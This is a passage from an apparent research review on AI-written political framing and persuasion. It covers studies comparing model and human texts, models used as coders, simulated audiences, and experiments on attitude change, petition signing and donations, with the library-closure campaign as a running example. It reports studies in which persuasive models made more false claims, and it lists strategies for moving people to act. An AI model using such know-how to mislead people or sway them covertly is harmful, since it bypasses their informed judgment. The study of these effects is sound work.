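The difference in wording matters most for resonance. Real posts named people and used slang and details of the event, while ChatGPT's posts relied on abstract or dramatic ideological language. Protesters in Ketelaars's surveys repeated specific blame far more often than abstract blame, so abstract posts should resonate less. But the researchers put no real posts in their prompts. Someone who gave a model council minutes and a few hundred complaints from residents could well get more concrete writing.

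Variety also matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who wanted to fake letters from 500 residents would have a problem if they all had the same length and mood, while the library campaign needs only one good leaflet.

Imitations of individual politicians show the same uniformity. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) examined tweets that three models from 2024 wrote in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Trump's own tweets contained about nine different words for every hundred words of text, while the imitations contained only one to three. Some of this gap comes from the study's design, because each model wrote 3,000 tweets per politician from the same short prompt, and only on economics and healthcare. A classifier that used just eight features of style distinguished the imitations from the originals about as well as a much more complex one.

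### Blame, experience and familiar stories

Models can also differ from human writers in how readily they attack. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compares eight speeches by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein with eight that ChatGPT wrote in their names in February 2024. It examines presuppositions, which are claims a speaker treats as already agreed. For example, Meloni's promise to "smash the Euromonster" presupposes that there is a monster.

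ChatGPT used loaded presuppositions more often than the politicians did, but mostly to state a position, whereas the politicians used many of theirs to criticize opponents. It also wrote nearly the same sentence for very different politicians. It had Le Pen say she wanted to build a Europe that listens to its peoples, Macron a stronger and more welcoming one, and Schlein a fairer and more humane one. A marcher would probably not give any of these as a reason for coming.

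Sixteen speeches are too few to establish a general rule, and other studies had contrary results. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), the odds of expressing conflict were about twice as high for a model's argument as for a human comment that had changed someone's opinion. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) found that GPT-4o used name-calling about as much as human writers did. A model's use of attacks seems to depend heavily on what the user asks for, so an evaluator who tried only one neutral prompt could easily underestimate it.

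*I understand your perspective* also compared the successful human comments with ones that had changed nobody's opinion. The successful comments were more likely to convey knowledge and similarity (having something in common with the reader). The models' most noticeable excess was instead in expressions of support, where their odds were more than six times those of the successful comments.

Models may be worse at arguing from experience. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people more often draw on their own lives in essays, whereas model-written essays rely more on statistics and logic and also cite experts. In the library example, a parent might describe the Saturday queue for the computers, while a model might write a paragraph on literacy rates. The model's paragraph might be the better argument, but the parent's account is closer to experiential fit. A model can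 invent such a parent, or a campaigner can supply a real one.

*Generative AI and migration narratives* (2026) reports that AI-generated stories about migration reinforced dominant narrative patterns and left out dissenting or mixed voices. Such familiar stories could help with narrative fidelity, but they would hinder a movement that wants to change how people see migration.

We cannot tell from any of these differences which text would work better. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted almost twice as many three-part lists in model texts as in texts by human experts, and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions, but a reader may not notice or care. An evaluator who marked texts down for sounding like a machine would have misjudged them in two other studies. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch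 and colleagues, 2026) found that a cross-section of the British public rated a model's imitations of panellists on a television debate as more authentic than what the panellists had really said, and that differences in style did not affect the ratings. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written by a model were harder to read than those written by people, but outperformed them.

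### Models as coders

To score thousands of narratives on the resonance criteria, evaluators would probably need a model to do most of the coding. *Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives* (Poole-Dayan, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on public narratives, which are speeches that organizers write to mobilize people. In this method, which Marshall Ganz teaches at Harvard, speakers tell a "story of self" about what shaped their values, a "story of us" about what the group shares, and a "story of now" about why the group must act. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign used the method to train its volunteer leaders.

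The researchers had two experts mark each sentence of eight narratives for 14 elements. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same task using the same written definitions and reached an average F1 of 0.80. It did well on self, us, now, the challenge the speaker faced and the call to action. It did worse on urgency, the "dream" of what action could achieve and the "nightmare" of what would follow without it. An earlier version of the work, *LLMs for Public Narrative Understanding* (2025), reported trouble with both collective and forward-looking elements, but in the later version "us" was among the elements the model marked best.

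The model was weakest on urgency, the dream and the nightmare. Urgency is one of Benford's vocabularies of motive, and the other two codes are close to others on his list, so the model was weakest on part of what moves people from agreement to action. The experts struggled with these codes too. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.19 for urgency and 0.17 for the nightmare. They gave the same answer on the nightmare for 98% of sentences, but only because both left nearly every sentence unmarked. When agreement beyond chance is this low, we can't say how well a model should do.

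The codes also record only whether an element is present, so a dull call to action counts the same as a rousing one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the model on Donald Trump's 2024 convention speech, which alternated mostly between "self" and "now", and on Jacinda Ardern's speech after the Christchurch mosque shootings, which focused on "us" and "now". This analysis usefully describes how the speeches work but doesn't measure their effect.

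Frames are harder to identify in news articles because they are often implicit. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) describes an article whose heroes are researchers who say animals are doing fine and whose villains are environmental activists, although it seems at first to be about animals suffering from climate change. Otmakhova, Frermann and their annotators labelled 100 American articles on climate change for the hero, villain and victim, which of the three was the focus, how the article treated the conflict, and the broader cultural story behind it. Each combination of labels corresponded to one of 16 narrative frames.

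The best of six models reached an F1 of 0.72 when choosing the focus from three options and 0.53 when choosing the villain from ten. When a model had to choose the whole frame from 16 descriptions, the best score was 0.34, compared with 0.02 for always choosing the most common frame. These scores weight rare and common options equally. Weaker models tended to pick stereotyped characters, such as pollution as the villain, even when these did not match the article.

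People also found the whole frame hard to choose. They agreed on 37% of articles when they picked the frame from a description, but on 63% when they labelled its parts first and derived the frame from them. Models also improved when the researchers gave them the correct parts. A judge asked only whether a text resonates is therefore likely to be much less reliable than one asked several narrow questions about blame, remedy and audience.

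*Extracting Narrative Structure from Online Labor Discourse* (Ji, 2026) applies movement theory more directly, using a language model and categories drawn from Benford and Snow to label 26,104 Reddit posts and comments about work. On a sample of 180, the model's labels matched Ji's own coding 67.5% of the time. They matched 92% of the time on who was helping, which is usually an easy question, but only 58% on who was to blame and 53% on what the writer wanted. The model often labeled a story about workers as a group as a story about one worker. It also tended to record no culprit where Ji saw an implied criticism of capitalism or society. Ji was the only human coder, so some of these disagreements may reflect Ji's own readiness to see systemic blame.

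*Large Language Models and Social Movement Framing*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, covers 11,275 news articles from China, Britain and the United States about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. People first coded a sample for diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing. The author then compared three models' coding with theirs and used the best model to code the rest. Prognostic framing was more common than diagnostic framing, which the author interprets as a sign that journalists had turned a local dispute into a contest between powers. The abstract gives no figures for how closely the models matched the human coders. The articles show how newspapers framed the protests, which may differ a good deal from what protesters said to each other.

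The scoring rule can also make a model look better at labelling text than it is. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 labelled protest activities in news reports. An answer counted as correct if it included every activity on the experts' list, even if it also included others. A model that listed every possible activity would therefore score perfectly. F1 would penalize the extra activities because they lower precision.

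A model judge can be accurate without measuring whether a text would mobilize people. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) used automatic measures and a model judge to score 28,000 generated speeches for the British Parliament, partly on how well each speech matched the politics of its supposed party. This is a reasonable test of imitation, but a speech can sound exactly like its party and still bore its listeners. A judge with a stereotyped idea of the party might also give a caricature a higher score than a realistic speech.

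### Models in place of readers

An evaluator can also simulate an audience by describing a person to a model, giving it a leaflet and asking how that person would respond. For the library campaign, a model could play a parent, a commuter and a family on the new estate within a minute.

Gunjan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and others in which models given the backgrounds of real survey respondents reproduced how political subgroups had answered. But a model could also exaggerate whatever set a group apart, so *CoMPosT* (2023) introduced a way to measure such caricature in simulated people, including Republican and Democratic Twitter users.

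*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared simulated users with the real ones they stood for, drawn from more than 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 American election. When the model had more information about a user, its simulated replies were more coherent but also more stereotyped and exaggerated, and an evaluator could easily mistake that coherence for realism.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models in simulated group conversations avoided conflict and used fewer words about other people than humans do. If Snow and Benford are right that frames take shape through argument, a simulated town meeting would leave out much of the argument that determines whether a frame survives.

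These studies check whether simulated people talk and answer like real ones, but evaluating resonance requires knowing whether they prefer the same messages. A simulation could match a town's average opinion and still rank leaflets in the wrong order. The "civil rights" wording that lowered support among Californian voters would be a good test, because a stereotyped simulated voter would presumably like it. The evaluator would have to use a model trained before the result came out, since a later model might reproduce the result from its training data.

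### Which criteria need an audience

Frame consistency is the easiest of the six criteria to judge from text because a coder can check a campaign's leaflets for contradictions, although the coder can't check the campaign's conduct this way.

A coder can partly judge empirical credibility and experiential fit from the text by looking for concrete details, such as the scaffolding on the council offices or the Saturday queue for the computers, but only residents can say whether they recognize them.

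For narrative fidelity, a coder can identify the story that a text draws on, and the best model in the climate study reached an F1 of about 0.60 on broad cultural stories. But the coder can't tell from the text whether readers already hold that story. Similarly, for centrality, a coder can identify the values a text appeals to but not how those values rank in a reader's life. The two experts agreed on the values little better than chance, even though Ganz's method relies heavily on them.

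Articulator credibility depends almost entirely on the audience, since the most a text can do is name its speaker.

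## Experiments on whether models can change political attitudes

Many researchers have tested how model-written text affects people's political attitudes. They have found that a few minutes with a model can change what people say about a policy, sometimes by a lot. Their experiments provide much less evidence about whether people adopt a movement's account of their situation.

### What the standard experiment measures

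For the library, the usual experiment would go like this. Researchers recruit 2,000 residents and ask each of them to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the council should keep the library open. A computer picks half of them at random to chat with a model that argues for the library. The others, the control group, chat with a model about something harmless, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs. Then everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers subtract one average from the other:

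effect = average support after the persuasive chat − average support after the harmless chat

If the two groups' averages are 62 and 52, the effect is 10 points. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the conversation probably caused the difference. Some researchers use a single written message instead of a conversation.

This design tests consensus mobilization, but effects on attitudes have not reliably predicted effects on action. The design also doesn't show which frame people accepted. A resident might support the library because the model mentioned house prices, without blaming the council or its new offices.

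*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages written by older models on subjects such as a carbon tax changed attitudes roughly as much as messages written by ordinary people.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The experiments covered two American policy proposals, one to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents and one to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers coded any support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0.

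In the first experiment, in August 2025, talking to a model raised support for the immigration policy by 0.203 on this measure, or about 20 extra supporters per hundred people. Watching a human campaigner's video raised it by 0.135, or about 14 per hundred.

The models argued against the minimum wage increase and raised opposition to it by 0.136. The human figure of 0.059 is an estimate, because a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. Chen and his co-authors instead took the 0.097 found in their own earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two sets of participants. The immigration comparison is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk to a model.

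Both comparisons give the chatbot an advantage. In a typical conversation, the model wrote about 614 words over seven turns. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, or about 75 to 150 words at normal speaking speed. People who talked to a model therefore received several times as much argument and could have their objections answered. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and short videos, provided that people would agree to chat. It doesn't show that a model argues better than a person with the same time and chance to reply.

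The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 0.187, followed by GPT-5 (0.156), Gemini 3 (0.147) and Grok 4 (0.118). All four had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Claude's effect was 0.262 for the liberal position and 0.118 for the opposing one. But the two positions were argued to different people, so the models may not be better at liberal arguments. Opponents of these two policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters.

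The 0-or-1 scoring also affects the size of these numbers. Moving from neutral to mild agreement changes a person's score from 0 to 1, while moving from strong to mild disagreement leaves it at 0. An effect of 0.203 therefore can't be treated as twice as large as a 10-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Chatbots against people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by having people and models hold the same kind of typed conversation about British policies. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

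The models beat every group, leading ordinary participants by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The model's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when it had to match the length and speed of their replies. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Most of its advantage seems to come from how much it can say, which helps in a long private chat but makes little difference on a poster or in a two-minute speech to a council meeting.

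*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. GPT-4.5 showed a similar gap. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or individually tailored messages over a generic one. The *Science* study was much larger and so better able to detect a gap of three points. Even there, the short message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, which is encouraging for campaigns that rely mostly on leaflets.

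### Facts, stories and values

In each conversation, Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for facts and evidence, for personal stories, or for moral reframing, in which the model finds out what the person values and presents the policy as serving those values. Another asked for deep canvassing, in which the model listens at length before it argues. The table compares each instruction with the basic one. It also gives the number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third of the three experiments, which used the most advanced models.

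| Instruction | Difference in points, all experiments | Difference in points, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mix of all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| What other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
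| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The fact-based instruction persuaded people most, and across the experiments, instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because when models described what other people think, they made nearly three times as many claims as under the basic instruction and persuaded slightly less. A checkable statistic about how many neighbours support the library may not give anyone a reason to support it.

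Moral reframing comes closest to a test of centrality, because it ties the policy to values that the person has just expressed. It did worse than using no strategy. Like the "civil rights" wording that lost support among Californian voters, this result is a reason not to assume that appeals to cherished values will work. But the model spent its first turns asking about values, which left less room for arguments, and it made only about two factual claims per conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of appealing to values from the effect of offering few facts.

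Hause Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about facts in election experiments published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in tests from 2016 and 2020.

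Effects were larger elsewhere. The journalist Sarah Kuta reports shifts of about ten points in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and effects were also in the double digits for a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Americans had presumably already heard nearly everything about Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, a model would have more influence over a new local dispute, such as the library closure, than over a long-running national one.

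Lin's team looked at 27 strategies in the models' messages and found that giving facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Argyle explains in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the team also forbade a model to use facts and found it much less persuasive. Chen and his co-authors object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general, in which case the drop would overstate the importance of facts.

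They used the same fact-based instruction as the *Science* study and found no overall gain from it. In their first experiment, it produced an effect of 0.196 on immigration, compared with 0.210 for a plain instruction to persuade.

| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-based instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 |
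| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Grok 4, August | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4, November | 0.104 | 0.137 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence for GPT is stronger, because both GPT models had considerably smaller effects with the instruction, while the gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only with the instruction that worked best in earlier research would have found an effect about half as large as with a plain request.

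To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition or attend a council meeting, had the strongest positive relation, and GPT-5 made many of them under the plain instruction. Sociologists would call this motivational framing, and it would be notable if it also won agreement. But Lin's team found explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies. Neither team assigned these strategies at random, and a model may well wait to suggest a petition until the person already sounds convinced.

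### Why the storytelling result is a narrow one

The table shows no evidence from the *Science* study that telling a model to use stories makes its conversations more persuasive. The estimated effect was close to zero overall and not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the tests. This result is not enough to conclude that facts persuade and narratives matter little.

However, the comparison is with a model that was also instructed to persuade. Conversations built around stories moved people about 8 points, as did conversations in which the models used their default approach under the basic instruction.

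The storytelling instruction also didn't separate stories from facts. It told models to weave relevant facts into their stories, and in the third experiment models made more factual claims when telling stories than under the basic instruction. A campaign would mix them too, since the scaffolding on the council offices counts against the council only as part of a story about where the library's money went.

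The instruction also called for an odd kind of story, a sympathetic one about someone the model had recently spoken to online. A chatbot that says it recently heard from a worried mother is not a credible source, and the reader has no connection with her. The instruction did not call for stories that a community already tells about itself, such as the one about the quarrymen's reading room, so the result is not evidence about narrative fidelity.

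Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments provide some further evidence that stories have no special advantage. Those who made more factual claims also persuaded more, and conversations that relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those that relied on facts. These findings cast doubt on Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which presents the power of facts as peculiar to chatbots because people rarely change minds by reciting lists of facts. However, Hackenburg and colleagues grouped stories, values and open questions together and used the persuaders' own descriptions of what they had done.

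Other studies are more favourable to stories. *Can AI tell good stories?*, by Chu and Liu (2024), compared ChatGPT's stories with human-written ones from earlier research. ChatGPT's often absorbed and persuaded readers just as well, and readers generally argued with them less. So models could write persuasive stories by 2024, although this comparison doesn't show whether a plain argument would have been more persuasive.

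*ARGUS* (2026) examines comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Comments with more of the qualities of a story were more likely to succeed, especially if they aroused curiosity or suspense, but comments that aroused surprise were less likely to succeed. The degree of storytelling predicted success better than whether a comment was classed as a story. This may help explain why an instruction to tell a story has so little effect, since even a dull anecdote satisfies it. However, the comments were not randomly assigned, so storytelling may not have caused the success, and people who write suspensefully may also argue better.

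Stories about the reader's own life are closer to a test of experiential fit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that writes personalized stories to make distant policy risks feel close. In two studies, these stories changed attitudes more than a standard short story did, by 0.16 points in one and 0.54 in the other. In the study with the smaller difference, readers found the standard story more moving, so emotion alone can't explain the personalized stories' advantage. The researchers calculate that emotional engagement accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the two results.

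Tailoring had a smaller effect in the *Science* study. Giving models a person's initial view, and in some tests also their age, party and education, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points. This counts somewhat against a theory in which everything depends on the fit between message and audience, because if people differed greatly in what persuades them, this information should have helped more. But age and party don't reveal the details of a person's daily life, such as queuing for the library computers every Saturday.

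### Claims that were persuasive and false

Most claims in the models' output were accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors checked more than 466,000 claims using a model with web search, which rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time under the fact-based instruction. With the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Lin's team found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the team had told the models to stick to facts.

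The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to invent evidence whenever this would help. That model made more inaccurate claims but was not more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce twenty facts in ten minutes runs out of accurate ones.

People rarely noticed false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. This is consistent with the idea that empirical credibility doesn't depend on truth. But participants saw only figures on a screen, not events they could observe for themselves, and there was no opponent to correct the figures.

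### Telling people that an AI wrote it

The most direct way to test articulator credibility is to keep a message the same and change only its supposed author. Stanford University (2025) describes four such experiments by a team that included the psychologist Zakary Tormala. Participants read a case against their own view, for example an argument against vaccination if they favoured vaccines. The researchers told some participants that people had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI wrote it were more open to it, and in one experiment they were also more willing to share it and look for more information.

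Other research finds that the AI label makes little difference. Researchers who used ChatGPT to challenge strongly held beliefs report little evidence that it succeeded because it was an AI (*Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, Tech Policy Press). Participants in Lin's experiments shifted their views even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, they knew an AI would try to persuade them.

Stories may be an exception. When Chu and Liu told readers that an AI had written a story, readers became less absorbed in it, argued with it more and agreed with it less. One explanation is that people think an AI argues fairly because it has no stake in the issue, but know that it has never lived through anything. If so, a campaign could safely admit that a model had prepared its costed plan for the library, but not that a model had written the story of the girl and her homework. This is a guess, because none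 of these experiments compares the effect of an AI label on an argument and on a story about the same issue.

These experiments show that the supposed author can matter even when the text doesn't change. But they compare an unnamed AI with unnamed people, so they don't show how much a model-written speech would gain from a trusted speaker, such as the retired librarian.

### How long the changes last

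In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors surveyed people who had talked to GPT-4o again about a month later, asking about the same issues. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In Lin's experiments, about a third remained after a month.

The effects were much smaller in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the experiment that had matched models against debaters and canvassers rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

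It is still surprising that one conversation of about 15 minutes had any lasting effect, and its persistence makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But these participants had no meetings or neighbours to reinforce the message, which might have prolonged the effect, and no organized opposition trying to undo it. The library campaign needs its supporters to stay convinced for only three weeks, until the council votes, but a campaign of a year or more could not rely on a single conversation.

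## Experiments on whether models can move people to act

The library campaign needs people to agree with its leaflet and come to the council meeting. Only a few experiments with language models have measured what people do after a conversation. Most of these measured whether people signed a petition or donated a small sum, both of which they can do online. Models can get people to do both, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

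### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Some people took part in both. Each used eight real petitions from established organizations. For example, the Electoral Reform Society wanted seats in parliament to match how people vote, and Compassion in World Farming wanted to end the suffering of mother pigs. The researchers replaced two of the petitions before the second experiment.

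Participants first rated their support for one of the petitions and for the organization behind it. About four in five then talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes.

Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted only people who opened a separate page, entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization and pressed a button.

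The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The second experiment used newer models and instructions designed to produce action. The new instructions can't explain the whole increase, because the effect of an instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also rose from about 12 points to about 16.

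These effects are large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petitions and found that their own effects matched or exceeded many of the earlier ones, including some from face-to-face canvassing. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments differed widely in the causes they promoted and the methods they used.

The design also largely removed two of the four reasons that Klandermans and Oegema gave for staying away from a demonstration. Everyone received an invitation, and practical barriers, such as needing a babysitter, were minimal. The experiments therefore show what effect a model can have on sympathy and motivation once a campaign has reached people and made the action easy.

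The participants could also raise money for the organizations. In the first experiment, they could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4. Those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. When they could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, they were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the petition's organization. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25p, and the persuasive conversations made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the petition's organization.

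Only one task required sustained effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click raised 3p for the organization. Those who had talked to a persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty is excluded. This is only one unusual task, but it gives little reason to expect that a model that can persuade people to sign a petition could also get them to do tedious work for a cause.

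### Why opinions and signatures came apart

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instruction to make 15 versions of the persuasive conversation. Across these versions, the correlation between the increase in support for the petition and the increase in signing was 0.05, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. If changing minds were the way to get signatures, the versions that raised support more should also have raised signing more.

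These correlations compare versions of a conversation rather than individual people, so a person's opinion of a petition may still be related to whether they sign it. But a researcher who knew only which version changed opinions most could not have picked the version that would collect the most signatures.

The correlations also rest on very few data points. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies. Chance variation in each version's measured effect would also tend to make a real relationship look weaker. We can therefore rule out a near-perfect correlation between the two effects, but not a moderate one.

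The results for factual instructions are stronger evidence because they come from direct comparisons of large groups of people. In the first experiment, telling a model to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions picked at random from a pool of 200. It increased signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In the second experiment, the factual instruction was again among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures.

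Versions from which people reported learning more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The information that made models so persuasive in the attitude experiments doesn't seem to be what gets people to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues then found that most of the change in opinion came from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from people who had. This closely matches Klandermans's distinction between consensus mobilization and action mobilization. The analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had started too high to rise further, and this did not explain the pattern.

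This difference could explain the missing correlation. Suppose text from one model moves opponents of the library petition from strong to mild disagreement. Average support rises, but none of these opponents signs. Text from another model contains little that is new to supporters but gets them to sign, so the petition gains signatures while average support hardly changes.

The experiments did not record which frame a person accepted, and neither a signature nor a change of opinion shows this. A parent who already wanted to keep the library open may sign without agreeing with the model's account of who is to blame.

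### Eight ways to ask

In the second experiment, the researchers gave models eight strategies from research on persuasion. The right-hand column shows how each might work for the library.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do | For the library |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage at an injustice | Describe the girl finding the closure notice |
| Implementation intentions | Have the person plan when, where and how to act | Settle on signing tonight, once the children are asleep |
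| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Call the reader a parent who speaks up |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | Agree that children need books, then promise to sign |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine having done nothing | Picture walking past the locked door |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the problem | Explain who uses the library and what it costs |
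| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | Recall how residents saved the swimming pool |
| Combined | Choose freely among the others | Use whichever suits the person |

The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Implementation intentions raised it by 21.2 points and commitment escalation by 20.6. Issue information raised it the least, by 16.2 points.

This order fits framing theory. Issue information is mostly diagnostic framing, which does more to get people to agree than to get them to act. The two best single strategies help people move from agreeing to acting. They have no exact counterpart among Benford's vocabularies of motive, which give people reasons to act but don't help them plan when to act.

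However, the gap between the best and worst strategies was only 7.5 points, and even the worst produced about two-thirds of the best one's effect. With about 1,000 people per strategy, two equally good strategies could differ by up to four points by chance. The choice of strategy seems to matter less than having a conversation about the petition at all. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using models this way is probably getting people's attention.

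The experiments had no group that only read a leaflet or saw the petition with a short request to sign, so they can't show how much of the effect depended on a conversation.

### Asking for money

Donations allow a more direct comparison with professionals. In their last experiment comparing models with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the same charity. A control group talked about something non-political.

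The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the model raised it by 21.3p. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The researchers had told it to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy they took from the research on petitions.

The result is strong evidence that a model can raise money by text, but weaker evidence that it is a better fundraiser than a canvasser, because canvassers may rely on their voice and presence, which they can't use when typing.

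The model's effect here was also much larger than in the first petition experiment, where it was 4.9% of the bonus. That experiment used older models and less familiar causes, but it also instructed the models to get a signature rather than a donation. Persuading someone to support a cause in one way may do little to make them support it in another, so a campaign that needs money, signatures and a full public gallery might have to ask for each separately.

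*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) found a similarly small role for strategy in 1,017 conversations from 2019 in which people tried to persuade others to donate to charity. Three language models labeled every persuasive message with one or more of 41 strategies. The broad type of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who gave, by a rough statistical measure. Guilt was the only strategy linked to fewer donations; the donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower when persuaders used it. But persuaders may have turned to guilt when they were already failing, so it may not have caused the refusals.

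*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* warns that personalized charity appeals may backfire when they don't match the reader. If a model wrongly guessed from someone's age that they had children who use the library, its appeal could do worse than a leaflet written for everyone.

### Manipulation in three countries

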